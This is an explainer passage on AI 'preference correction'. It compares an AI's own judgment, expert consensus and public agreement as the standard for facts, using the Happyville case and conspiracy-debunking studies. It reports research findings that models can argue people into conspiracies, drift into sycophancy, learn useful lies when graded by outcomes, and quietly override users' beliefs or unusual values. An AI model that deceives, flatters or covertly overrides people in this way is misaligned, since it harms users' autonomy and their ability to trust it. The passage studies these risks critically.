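# Who decides which beliefs are false when an AI corrects people's preferences

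## What does it mean to correct a preference that rests on a false belief?

People want many things only because of something they believe. A man buys a herbal remedy because he thinks it will cure his cough. Residents of a town ask for a water filter because they think the water gives them cancer. If the belief is false, an assistant that gives people exactly what they asked for may leave them no closer to their goal. One response is preference correction, which replaces the preference someone states with the one they would have if they held the belief judged true instead of the one judged false. Some person or system has to make that judgment, and much of the difficulty is deciding who or what it should be.

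This question matters in practice because developers mostly build AI systems to serve preferences. AI alignment is the field that tries to make these systems act reliably in accordance with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's dominant practice as treating preferences as an adequate representation of those values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they preferred. If they preferred an answer because of a false belief, the training still makes the model more likely to give answers like it. One of the paper's objections to the dominant practice is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference based on reasons can be mistaken by the person's own standards, and preference correction aims to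 fix this kind of mistake.

### How a belief feeds a preference

Miriam gets a flu shot only because she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives this example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* and argues that most of what people value is connected in this way, with one thing wanted for the sake of another. He quotes David Hume on where such a chain ends. Hume's example is a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. A basic preference is for something a person wants for its own sake, which in this case is freedom from pain. For decisions about vaccines or drinking water, we can treat health as basic, since hardly anyone disputes that it is worth having. The other preferences in the chain depend on beliefs about what leads to what.

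De Font-Reaulx puts this into a formula. The value of an outcome o to a given person is whatever o is worth to them in itself, written r(o), plus the difference they expect o to make to every other outcome x that they care about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

To find the impact, one takes the person's expected value with o and subtracts their expected value without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x given o) + V(not x) · P(not x given o)] − [V(x) · P(x given not o) + V(not x) · P(not x given not o)]

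The probabilities are the person's own. Since the chances of x and of not-x add up to one, the expression shortens to a product:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

The left bracket is how much the person cares about x, and the right bracket is how much difference they think o makes to x. If Miriam believed she was already immune to the flu, the right bracket would be zero and the vaccine would be worth nothing to her, however much she dreaded the flu. De Font-Reaulx adds that a full version needs probabilities about what causes what, not just about what tends to occur together. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, but throwing away the lighter doesn't lower anyone's risk.

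His own test case for correction is a person who values smoking because they falsely believe that it has a negligible effect on their health, and who would not smoke otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to this person, a serious illness −100, and good health 0. They believe that smoking raises their chance of the illness by one percentage point, so smoking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to them, and they smoke. Their preference would flip at a rise of 10 points. If the true rise is 20 points, correcting the belief makes smoking worth 10 − 20 = −10, and they would rather not smoke, even though their tastes and their fear of illness haven't changed.

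The correction changed one probability but not the values the smoker assigned, the 10 and the 100. Preference correction is therefore not a way to make people healthier. A smoker who values the habit at 30 still gains from it at the higher risk (30 − 20 = 10). If an AI corrected this person's belief and then counted them as wanting to quit, it would be replacing their values with its own.

### Telling a false belief from an unusual value

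The formula clearly separates beliefs from values. Preference correction changes only the probabilities, not r(o) or the value a person places on health, so there is nothing to correct when someone says they know the odds and would still rather smoke.

Outside the formula, nobody can observe a person's preferences and beliefs separately. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. His behaviour is the same either way, and only other evidence, such as earlier signs that he hates anchovies, makes the mistake the better explanation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even favouring simpler models of human decisions does not rule out absurd readings of behaviour, including one in which people systematically act against their own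 preferences.

The usual tools make this harder. A system using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone finds rewarding from their behaviour, might infer from Miriam's choice of the vaccine that she likes being vaccinated. A standard utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much a person values them, cannot record that she wants one thing because of another. Neither represents the belief behind her preference, so a system built on either has nothing to correct. An AI that corrects preferences must therefore separately judge what the person believes and what is true, and a mistake about either spoils the correction.

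Ordinary speech mixes belief and value too. "The water isn't safe" can mean that the chance of illness is high, or that any chance at all is too much to impose on people. A measurement can show that someone is wrong about the chance of illness, but not that they tolerate too little risk.

### From informed preferences to extrapolated volition

Economists and philosophers worked on this idea well before anyone proposed it for machines. In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which may rest on errors, from their true preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Richard Brandt, a moral philosopher, proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version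 of that person would want their actual self to want. Philosophers call these informed-preference theories.

All three were trying to say what is good for someone, or which preferences deserve weight, and for that purpose it is mostly enough to refer to "the facts" without saying where they come from. The fully informed self knows the truth because the philosopher has stipulated it. Brandt came closest to specifying a source, since he tied the relevant information to the science of the person's own day and to publicly accessible evidence. But none of the three had to build a system to find the facts.

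Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to AI. He asked what goal a very powerful AI should have, and answered that it should act on what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as those wishes agree. Preference correction covers only the first condition, knowing more. The rest of the proposal also considers how people would reason and what sort of people they would become. Yudkowsky described it as a starting procedure that could replace itself with something people wanted more, and he warned that his thinking had already moved on by the time he published it.

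Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that, in a plain sense, Fred wants box B, because he wanted the box with the diamond in it and picked A only on a guess. Giving him box A as requested does not help him.

Yudkowsky introduced a measure he called distance to keep such reasoning in check. It describes how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation; at a medium distance, they would need long education and argument; and at a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Fred and the boxes are a short-distance case. Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life a helpful human should act on an extrapolated wish only if the friend would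 readily agree with it, and should not override Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He did not extend this rule to a genie with the power to grant a disastrous wish.

The diamond example makes correcting a preference look easier than it usually is, because Fred can look in the box and see that it is empty. Most beliefs that matter for public decisions can't be checked so directly. A resident who drinks suspect water for thirty years and stays well learns very little about whether it was dangerous, and a neighbour who falls ill learns only slightly more. In such cases, people can hear the explanation many times and still disagree, even though the question is a simple matter of fact.

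Yudkowsky mentions in passing that the AI supplies Fred's missing fact. It combines what it knows of Fred's mind with other knowledge it possesses, "such as which box contains the diamond", so the AI is its own authority on the facts. Yudkowsky doesn't argue for this arrangement, and an example this simple hardly needs an argument.

### Three candidates for the facts

The factual standard is the source whose judgment is treated as fact when an AI corrects a preference. Truth itself cannot be the standard, because nobody can consult it except through some source. Three sources are the obvious candidates.

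The AI can rely on its own judgment, as in Yudkowsky's sketch. It can defer to expert consensus, the view held by the large majority of people with recognised competence on the question. Or it can defer to public agreement, a view that the people concerned accept, whether by simple majority or across groups that usually disagree. On a great many questions, now including whether smoking is harmful, all three give the same answer, so it doesn't matter which one the AI uses.

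### Correcting the count and correcting the person

Once an AI has a standard, it can correct a preference in two ways. It can try to change the person's belief in conversation, so that the person revises the preference themselves. Or it can leave the belief as it is and give weight to the corrected preference in the tally of people's wants that it uses to decide what to do, whether for one user or a whole town.

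Yudkowsky lists several things one might do for Fred, and they fit this distinction fairly well. Advising Fred to ask for box B, or opening the boxes so that he can look, corrects him in conversation. Handing him box B when he asked for A corrects his preference in the count. Moving the diamond into box A is harder to classify, because Fred gets both the box he named and the diamond, and never learns that he was wrong. One can also let Fred make his mistake, in the hope that he will choose more carefully next time.

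Correcting a belief through conversation may fail, leaving the person with both the belief and the preference. But the person can answer back, which is useful if the AI is the one in error. If the AI instead corrects preferences when counting them, it needs nobody's agreement, and the change may go unnoticed. Both methods are open to the charge of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe or understand. The charge can apply even in conversation if the AI quietly chooses which evidence to show.

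### Happyville

The standard test case is *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney 1992), a two-page puzzle for economists that makes the reader Director of Environmental Protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A naturally occurring substance contaminates the drinking water. Every resident believes it may be responsible for the town's above-average cancer rate and is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The Director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance, including some who work for an activist group that campaigns against environmental causes of cancer. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents get. Each would stake their professional reputation on it being harmless, though they grant that nobody could ever prove this. The Director has explained this to the residents repeatedly and skillfully, but they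 deeply distrust government officials and remain unconvinced and frightened.

Portney then asks what the annual benefits of cleaning the water are. Economists generally measure benefits by willingness to pay, which gives $1,000,000. If we go by the experts' finding instead, the benefits look more like zero. He also allows for a number in between, but doesn't choose among these answers.

Correction in conversation has already failed in Happyville, so the remaining question is whether to correct the residents' preference in the count. Portney gives no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented, as is the AI that advises the Director. A filter costs 100 per household and removes the risk of illness entirely. The illness would cost a household 1,000, so the filter is worth having if the chance of illness is above 10%. The residents put that chance at 20%, the experts at 1%, and the AI, after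 reviewing the evidence itself, at 12%.

| Factual standard | Chance of illness | Expected loss the filter prevents | Net gain per household | Install the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agreement (the residents) | 20% | 200 | +100 | Yes |
| The AI's own judgment | 12% | 120 | +20 | Yes |
| Expert consensus | 1% | 10 | −90 | No |

Everyone in this table wants the same thing, values health equally, and agrees on the price of a filter. The decision depends entirely on whose figure goes into the calculation. An AI that says it is simply giving people what they would want if they knew the facts has not said which row it is using. Looking for a verdict that all three figures support does not help here, because some are above the 10% threshold and others are below it.

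The AI sides with the residents, though its estimate is eight points below theirs and only two above the threshold. If it had estimated 9%, the filter would have shown a loss of 10 per household and the AI would have sided with the experts. A small error in reading the evidence could therefore reverse what the town gets.

Under public agreement, the residents keep the belief they have only because they are unanimous. If one household had read the experts' report and put the risk at 1%, the AI would correct that household's estimate to 20% and count the household as wanting a filter that it does not want.

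The difficulty with Ben and his anchovies arises here too. A household willing to pay up to 200 for the filter may believe it faces a 20% chance of an illness that would cost it 1,000. Or it may accept the experts' 1% estimate but dread the illness so much that it puts the cost at 20,000. A survey of willingness to pay would record 200 in both cases. Under the expert standard, the AI should correct the first household and leave the second alone, but it cannot tell from the survey which is which.

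Portney also imagines that the contaminant came from a factory, that a survey of the best available kind produced the $1,000 figure, and that someone has sued the polluter. He asks whether a reader who accepted benefits of $1,000,000 would also support $1,000,000 a year in damages, even though the best experts can find no harm in the substance. When residents pay for their own filter, they bear most of the cost of their false belief. In the lawsuit the polluter would pay, so it is much harder to argue that respect for the residents is reason enough to leave their belief uncorrected.

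### The populist and the paternalist

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, call the Director populist if he maximises social welfare calculated from the citizens' beliefs, and paternalistic if he uses his own beliefs instead. Both kinds of Director are benevolent. With the invented numbers, a populist Director uses the citizens' figure of 20% and installs the filter, while a paternalistic Director who shares the experts' view uses their 1% and does not.

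Salanié and Treich found, however, that the paternalistic Director may also invest in the clean-up. He is sure that the water is fine, but he has to consider how citizens respond to what he does, since their false belief has real effects on them.

People who think their tap water is polluted may buy bottled water instead. Lavaine's *Risk of pollution and the cost of misinformation* found that households took on this expense after residual waste plants opened in Mexico between 2000 and 2011. The study compared the change in their behaviour with the change in a comparison group. In France, bottled water costs about 100 times as much as tap water, according to *Modeling Quality and Price Perception in the Choice of Drinking Water* (Beaumais and Crastes dit Sourd, 2024).

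Suppose that without a filter, each Happyville household spends 150 a year on bottled water, and that the filter would reassure people enough to make them stop. Buying the bottled water is sensible by the household's own estimate, since it expects to avoid a loss of 200. The paternalistic Director still doesn't accept that the water is dangerous, but he installs the filter because it costs 100 per household, which saves each one 50.

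*Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (Johansson-Stenman, 2008) shows that well-being depends on perceived risk as well as actual risk, partly because of fear. If the residents bought no bottled water and only worried, the filter would still be worth its cost at the experts' 1% whenever avoiding a year of worry was worth more than 90 to a household, since avoiding the illness itself accounts for the remaining 10. This holds only if the filter ends the worry, which it might not, because some residents could take the new equipment as proof that the officials had known about the danger all along.

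The paternalist's position is still not quite the populist's, though both take the residents' belief into account. The populist treats the belief as true of the water, while the paternalist counts how it affects the residents. If people neither bought bottled water nor worried much, the populist would still clean the water and the paternalist would leave it. In *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, Johansson-Stenman defends the paternalist's position by assuming that policy should be concerned with people's expected welfare and not with their preferences as such. He accepts that this sometimes implies a degree of paternalism.

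People's reactions also matter when they underestimate a danger. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* presents a general model of a regulator whose beliefs differ from those of the people regulated. In many situations, the adjustment to the best policy depends on how far apart the beliefs are, not on which side sees the greater risk. Happyville's residents all share the same belief, but Salanié and Treich (2005) point out in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* that perceptions of risk vary within the population as well as between the public and the best experts. In a real town, a filter that reassures some residents may seem like a waste of money to others.

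If the experts are right, persuasion would still be the cheapest remedy. A household that believed them would buy neither a filter nor bottled water and would bear an expected loss of 10, compared with 100 for the filter and 150 for the bottles. But the Director of Happyville has tried persuasion, and nobody believes him. An AI in his place that adopts the experts' view therefore needs to use two probabilities for the same water, 1% to estimate how much illness there will be and 20% to predict what the residents will do. If it used 1% for both, it would expect the residents to act as though they had changed their minds, so it would save each household the 100 for the filter but leave it paying 150 for bottled water.

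## Should the AI's own judgment of the facts decide?

Yudkowsky gives no argument for letting the AI rely on its own knowledge of the facts, but a defender could build one from three premises. The first is that people want their aims served in the real world, not just in the world as they imagine it. The second is that whoever judges the facts most reliably is best placed to serve those aims. The third is that the AI is, or soon will be, the most reliable judge of some questions. If all three are true, an AI that corrects preferences should go by its own judgment on those questions.

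It is hard to deny that most wants are about the real world. Miriam wants to avoid the flu, and a useless injection would not protect her even if it made her feel protected. Some people also value running their own affairs for its own sake, even when they make mistakes. De Font-Reaulx's formula includes that wish among the person's values, so an AI that ignored it would serve them badly even if it had the facts right.

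"The most reliable judge" is harder to define. A person needs someone who is right about the question at hand, and a good overall record doesn't guarantee that. The judge must also use its knowledge on the person's behalf. A salesman may know far more about water filters than his customers but use that knowledge to make a sale rather than to help them.

The case for letting the AI judge the facts rests largely on the breadth of its knowledge. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) suggest in *Just the Facts* that even a well-informed human knows only a small fraction of the evidence against all the conspiracy theories that people might bring up. On an everyday question such as whether tap water is safe, a toxicologist may be a better judge than a chatbot, but most people who worry about their tap water have no toxicologist to ask. The AI is the best judge available to them if it is more reliable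 than their own judgment and the other advice they can get.

Someone other than the AI has to establish that its judgment of the facts is reliable. An AI that misjudges the water may also misjudge how much it knows about water, so its confidence means little until an outsider has compared how confident it was in the past with how often it was right.

### Accuracy as a floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose checking an AI's factual accuracy with outside tests (calibration benchmarks and forecasting scores) instead of the approval of human raters. They want developers to train AI to solve people's actual problems while staying accurate, honest and lawful. They call this requirement a floor that popular preference cannot lower. Above it, an AI may adapt to local customs and reasonable differences in values.

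They object that raters say they want accurate answers but reward answers that feel right given what they already believe. They cite surveys in which the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, an error that training on approval would pass on to the AI. When raters can't judge the substance of an answer, they also judge it by how fluent, long and confident it is.

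Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches results. If an AI is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. But a well-calibrated AI may still be unable to tell which cases are which. If 12% of towns have dangerous water, an AI that answers "12%" for every town is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't identify the towns with dangerous water.

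Forecasting scores ask for more. A common one, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, so lower is better. Suppose that the chance of illness in Happyville really is 12%, as the AI in the invented example estimates. Its expected score then depends on the answer it gives:

- 12%: 0.12 × 0.88² + 0.88 × 0.12² = 0.106
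- 20%, the residents' figure: 0.12 × 0.80² + 0.88 × 0.20² = 0.112
- 1%, the experts' figure: 0.12 × 0.99² + 0.88 × 0.01² = 0.118

The AI does best by giving its real estimate, whereas raters from the town would probably have preferred 20%. But the differences are small, so it would take a few hundred observed cases to show with any confidence that 12% was a better forecast than 20%.

Kazeev and Phan warn against grading an AI by results alone. Inflated confidence in a treatment helps patients stick to it, so an AI that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the AI may do, and no benefit to the patient justifies an exception. The argument from people's aims needs this limit, because a lie would sometimes serve someone's aims in the real world better than the truth.

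### Who chooses the tests?

Using tests instead of raters to establish the facts seems to leave the same problem, since somebody must decide what goes into the tests. Kazeev and Phan concede that a commitment to outside benchmarks belongs to a particular tradition, but argue that accuracy differs in kind from popular values because it depends on reality. No survey of what people prefer could settle whether a forecast was right. Developers also choose the raters, so in practice, they say, "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whoever the annotation budget happened to cover. They want developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can contest it.

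Kazeev and Phan also separate the choice of facts from the choice of goals. One could score advice about schooling by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They choose the measure according to the user's own goal, and where that goal is in dispute, they treat the choice as a legitimate question of values.

These replies work well for forecasts, which can be checked against what happens. They work less well for benchmarks of settled facts, because someone has to write the answer key, usually by looking up what experts accept. A high score on such a test shows that the AI agrees with experts, which is a reason to trust it over a layperson but little reason to trust it over the experts. The choice of questions also matters, since a model that scores well on a test with fifty questions about vaccines and none about police misconduct may still be a poor judge of the police. A model trained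 for truthfulness may also end up with a political lean.

Both kinds of test are hard to apply in Happyville. Nobody could ever prove the substance harmless, so there will be no outcome to score the AI's 12% estimate against, and it can only be checked against the ten assessors' finding. Many of the factual disputes that divide the public are like this, probably because people stop arguing about questions that an outcome settles quickly.

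### Why average accuracy is not enough

Even a perfect test of average accuracy would measure the wrong thing. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of yes-or-no claims and a person about 90%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Their answers would then be distributed as follows.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
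| **AI right** | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| **AI wrong** | 4.5% | 0.5% |

On a yes-or-no claim, two parties who are both wrong agree with each other. The AI and the person therefore disagree about only 14% of claims, and the AI is right about 9.5 of those 14, or 68%. An AI has a belief to correct only when it disagrees with the person, so 68% is the figure that should concern anyone whose preference it replaces. In general, if the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability b, the AI's accuracy in their disagreements is

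a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

An AI should become less confident when a reliable person disagrees with it. If it is 95% confident, the odds that it is right are 19 to 1. A person who is right nine times out of ten is nine times as likely to contradict the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. After hearing the objection, the AI should therefore divide its odds by nine, which leaves about 2.1 to 1, or 68%. If it still claimed 95% confidence, it would be giving the person's view no weight.

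Odds of 2.1 to 1 justify a correction if a wrong correction does no more harm than leaving a false belief alone, but not if it does three times as much. In Happyville, for instance, leaving a false belief alone wastes only the price of a needless filter, while a wrong correction would deny a household a filter it needed and risk the illness.

The AI's errors and the person's are rarely independent, because the AI learns from text that people wrote, and the person may have read some of the same text. Suppose that both are wrong about 4% of claims instead of 0.5%, with their overall accuracy unchanged. The AI alone is then wrong about 1% of claims and the person alone about 6%. They disagree about 7%, and the AI is right in six-sevenths of those cases, or 86%. This makes the AI look like a better corrector, but the mistakes they share are now eight times as common, and disagreements between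 them cannot reveal those mistakes. If the person shares all of the AI's errors, the AI is right in every disagreement but still wrong about 5% of claims. If the two are never wrong about the same claim, the AI is right in 10 out of 15 disagreements, or 67%.

So with these averages, the AI is right in at least two-thirds of disagreements, however their errors are correlated. But this holds only for all claims taken together. On claims about their own circumstances, the person might be right 97% of the time and the AI 90%. If their errors are independent, the AI is then right in just 22% of their disagreements. A resident who says that the water turns brown after heavy rain could well be in this position, and an AI that relied on its overall accuracy would still correct them.

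### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

A 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and an AI summarised the theory in a sentence. They rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with the chatbot. Belief fell by an average of 20% among the 2,190 participants, and the drop lasted at least two months, according to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. A later check of a sample of the AI's arguments found that 99% were true. Around a quarter of participants gave up their theory, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*.

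These were large effects for a kind of belief that corrections usually shift only modestly. *Just the Facts* reports two experiments, with 2,193 American adults, that looked for the cause. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, told it to inform instead of persuade, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect persisted in all of these versions. It fell substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, although the AI still said that the theory was false.

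This is encouraging for anyone who would let an AI correct people. Participants seem to have responded much more to the reasons than to the machine's verdict alone, and a person can question a reason or look it up. If the AI instead corrects preferences when counting them, the person never sees the reasons and so can't check them.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that the AI should decide what is true, because the researchers chose which side it would argue. In 2024, they instructed it to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory in question. A chatbot under the same instructions would presumably have argued against a true theory as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that AI can also argue people into believing conspiracy theories.

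### When the facts are still coming in

An AI arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on many published rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method would still work on new theories, which have fewer. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses cover 472 and 1,042 American adults, respectively, with conspiratorial views about the event. The researchers assigned half of the participants to a conversation of at least five rounds with a Google Gemini model that argued against their theory, a quarter to read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items, and the rest to debate with the AI whether cats or dogs make better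 companions.

| Change in belief in own theory (0–100 scale) | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking conversation compared with cats and dogs | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Debunking conversation compared with fact sheet | −5.6 | −6.5 |

The fact sheet itself thus lowered belief by only about a point more than a chat about pets did. The conversation did have an effect, but it was at most half the size of the effect in the 2024 study. The standardised effects were 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second, against 0.79 and 1.15 in the 2024 study's two experiments.

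The AI argued differently depending on how much was known. Almost nothing was public about the motives of Trump's attacker, so the AI spent less of the conversation on facts and logic than it did with older theories, and more on arguing for caution while evidence is scarce. Participants' trust in the official explanation did not measurably rise, perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation to trust. More information was available after Kirk's death, and the AI used it. Trust in the official account rose by about five points compared with the cats-and-dogs group. These results are roughly what one would want from a correction under uncertainty, which should weaken an unsupported belief without making people certain of a new one.

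Whether the benefit carries over to later events is less clear. Police caught a second gunman two months after the first attempt on Trump's life. The odds of expecting the truth to stay hidden were then about half as high among participants who had had the debunking conversation as among the others. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a church shooting in Michigan, found no such difference.

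Both events happened after the models' training had ended, so Costello and colleagues put a list of facts in the AI's instructions, compiled from major news organisations and sorted into confirmed facts, debunked claims and open questions. In the Trump experiment the AI had no other source. In the Kirk experiment it could also search the web to verify facts, yet in 34 conversations it told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of these involved people counted as conspiracy believers, and leaving them out barely changes the immediate results. But in all 34 the AI was wrong about the central fact of the case, and the person it was correcting was presumably right.

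In ordinary use, nobody prepares such a list for each event, so an AI has to find and sort the evidence itself. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* suggests that others could manipulate the sources the AI finds. Some early suspicions of a cover-up also turn out to be correct. Costello and colleagues say one would hope that debunking fails in those cases, at least where evidence of the conspiracy is available, but such evidence often isn't available in the first week after an event.

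### The people who were not persuaded

An average fall in belief can hide the people who resisted correction. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own analysis of the transcripts from the 2024 study, which found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theories. One ended the conversation with "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Another complained that the chatbot accepted anything written down as true, and a third was less willing than the chatbot to treat official government sources as proof of openness.

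Wardle and colleagues argue that such conversations may have strengthened the beliefs of those who resisted, and that some may now trust AI less in general. Several participants had said that liberals program all the chatbots. The transcripts cannot show how often any of this happened, and the paper presents reinforcement only as a risk to investigate. The Trump and Kirk experiments give some reason to think that firm believers can be persuaded. Initial confidence made no significant difference in the first, and in the second the conversation worked somewhat better on people who began more convinced. But the people Wardle and colleagues describe had built much of their lives around a theory, and someone can be very sure of a theory without having done that.

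The complaint about official sources deserves to be taken seriously as an argument. The residents of Happyville have the same objection to their Director. If people dispute whether the authorities are honest, an AI that cites the authorities is assuming they are, even if it quotes them accurately. To answer the objection, it would need evidence that doesn't depend on the authorities, such as a test that residents can run on their own water.

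### Do models correct the right thing?

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the model to challenge a belief. In ordinary use, a model has to notice the false belief by itself, recognise that the user holds it, and keep to its judgment when the user objects.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of whether AI assistants correct false information without being asked. A simulated user sends a paragraph dense with information, one piece of which is false, and makes no explicit request. A second model, which is given the false item, scores whether the assistant corrected it. This is one of six tests of behaviour that supports people's control over their own lives. Across all six, the 25 assistants tested showed low to moderate support, with wide differences between developers and between behaviours. Developers have released several generations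 of models since, so these levels are probably out of date. Because every paragraph contains an error, the test cannot show, even for newer models, how often an assistant would "correct" a paragraph that was entirely right.

Another of the six tests covers the opposite fault. The simulated user has a very unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional benefit such as money. The assistant does well if it helps the user act on the unusual value and badly if it steers them towards the money. Anthropic's models supported human agency the most overall but did worst on this test. An assistant that is good for users in most respects can evidently still treat an odd taste as a mistake, which is the same error as assuming a devoted smoker wants to quit.

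Preference correction also requires the AI to keep track of what the person believes. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. They gave 10 openly available models 1,000 statements, half of them false, in 18 phrasings. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points less often when the statement was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were right 14 points more often when the statement was false.

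The models were apparently answering whether X was true rather than the question they were asked. Their written reasoning often included a fact-check, and when it did, their answers about false statements were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% when it didn't. They were able to answer the question asked, since telling them not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81% for phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think", while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37%. The five largest models did well when the user claimed to be up to 80% confident of something false, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, when the user claimed to be 100% confident. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

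This confusion would be especially damaging in Happyville, where predicting who will buy bottled water depends on the residents' own estimates of the risk. A model that replaced its record of residents' beliefs with its own judgment of the facts would lose those estimates, most likely for the residents who were most certain. Instructing the model not to fact-check would prevent this, but Nguyen and Salim warn that the same instruction could suppress corrections that users need.

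Kazeev and Phan cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of models trained for approval to agree with users even when the user is wrong. If a model gives way whenever a user insists, the factual standard is in practice the user's persistence, not the AI's judgment. Never giving way is no better, because an objection can be evidence. By the arithmetic above, a first objection from someone who is usually right should lower the AI's confidence from 95% to 68%. Repeating the same objection three times adds no evidence and should not lower it further, but a new reason should. A useful test of steadiness would therefore have to vary the quality of the user's reasons as well as their insistence, and penalise a model for ignoring a good reason.

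### Where the AI's own judgment has a record

A competent AI would treat the finding of the ten assessors in Happyville as evidence. If they worked separately, the ten of them should move its estimate much more than one dissenting user does. An AI that had read their reports and still put the risk at 12%, rather than 1%, would need to point to something they had missed. Otherwise, the AI is more likely than the assessors to be wrong.

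The AI's own judgment has a better claim to decide other questions in the same town. It could forecast how many households will buy bottled water next year, and how many would stop if they had a filter, and people could check those forecasts against sales figures every year. The AI could build up the kind of record there that Kazeev and Phan ask for, and if it did better than the Director's advisers, he would have good reason to use its numbers over theirs. It can't build such a record on whether the water causes cancer, so its judgment on that question would depend on the assessors' work, even if people described it as the AI's own.

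## Should expert consensus decide?

If an AI's view of the water in Happyville depends on the ten assessors' work, it might as well adopt their finding. To follow expert consensus, an AI would only have to know who the experts are and what most of them think, which is usually easier to get right than the toxicology itself. Its report of the consensus would also be easier to check than its own judgment of the water, because anyone who doubted the report could ask the experts instead of redoing the toxicology.

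### Why defer to experts?

Nobody has time to learn enough toxicology, immunology and engineering to check their own water, vaccines and bridges, so people rely on specialists. Specialists also check one another, since a researcher can build a reputation by exposing a rival's mistake. *The Rightful Place of Science* describes science as an ongoing, communal way of testing claims that corrects itself when done well.

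Experts also leave a record that outsiders can inspect. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of an eclipse predicted over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can judge the prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day by looking up. A layperson who sees many such predictions come true has good reason to trust the astronomers without learning any astronomy. Laypeople will never be able to check the claim about Happyville's water this way, but the assessors may have a record on other substances.

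The case for deferring to expert consensus is a case for trusting people who really are experts. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial stock of true beliefs about a subject, far better than most people's, and the skill to use it to answer new questions. He distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise. The degrees, publications and prizes that an AI can observe are signs of reputation, and in some fields they are poor guides to expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have many credentials but much less proven expertise.

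### How researchers establish a consensus

One way to decide which beliefs are false is to ask experts. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of earth scientists on whether human activity contributes significantly to changes in global temperature. Of the 3,146 who took part, 82% said yes. Among the climate specialists who published mostly on climate change, 75 out of 77 did. The level of agreement therefore depends on how narrowly one defines "expert".

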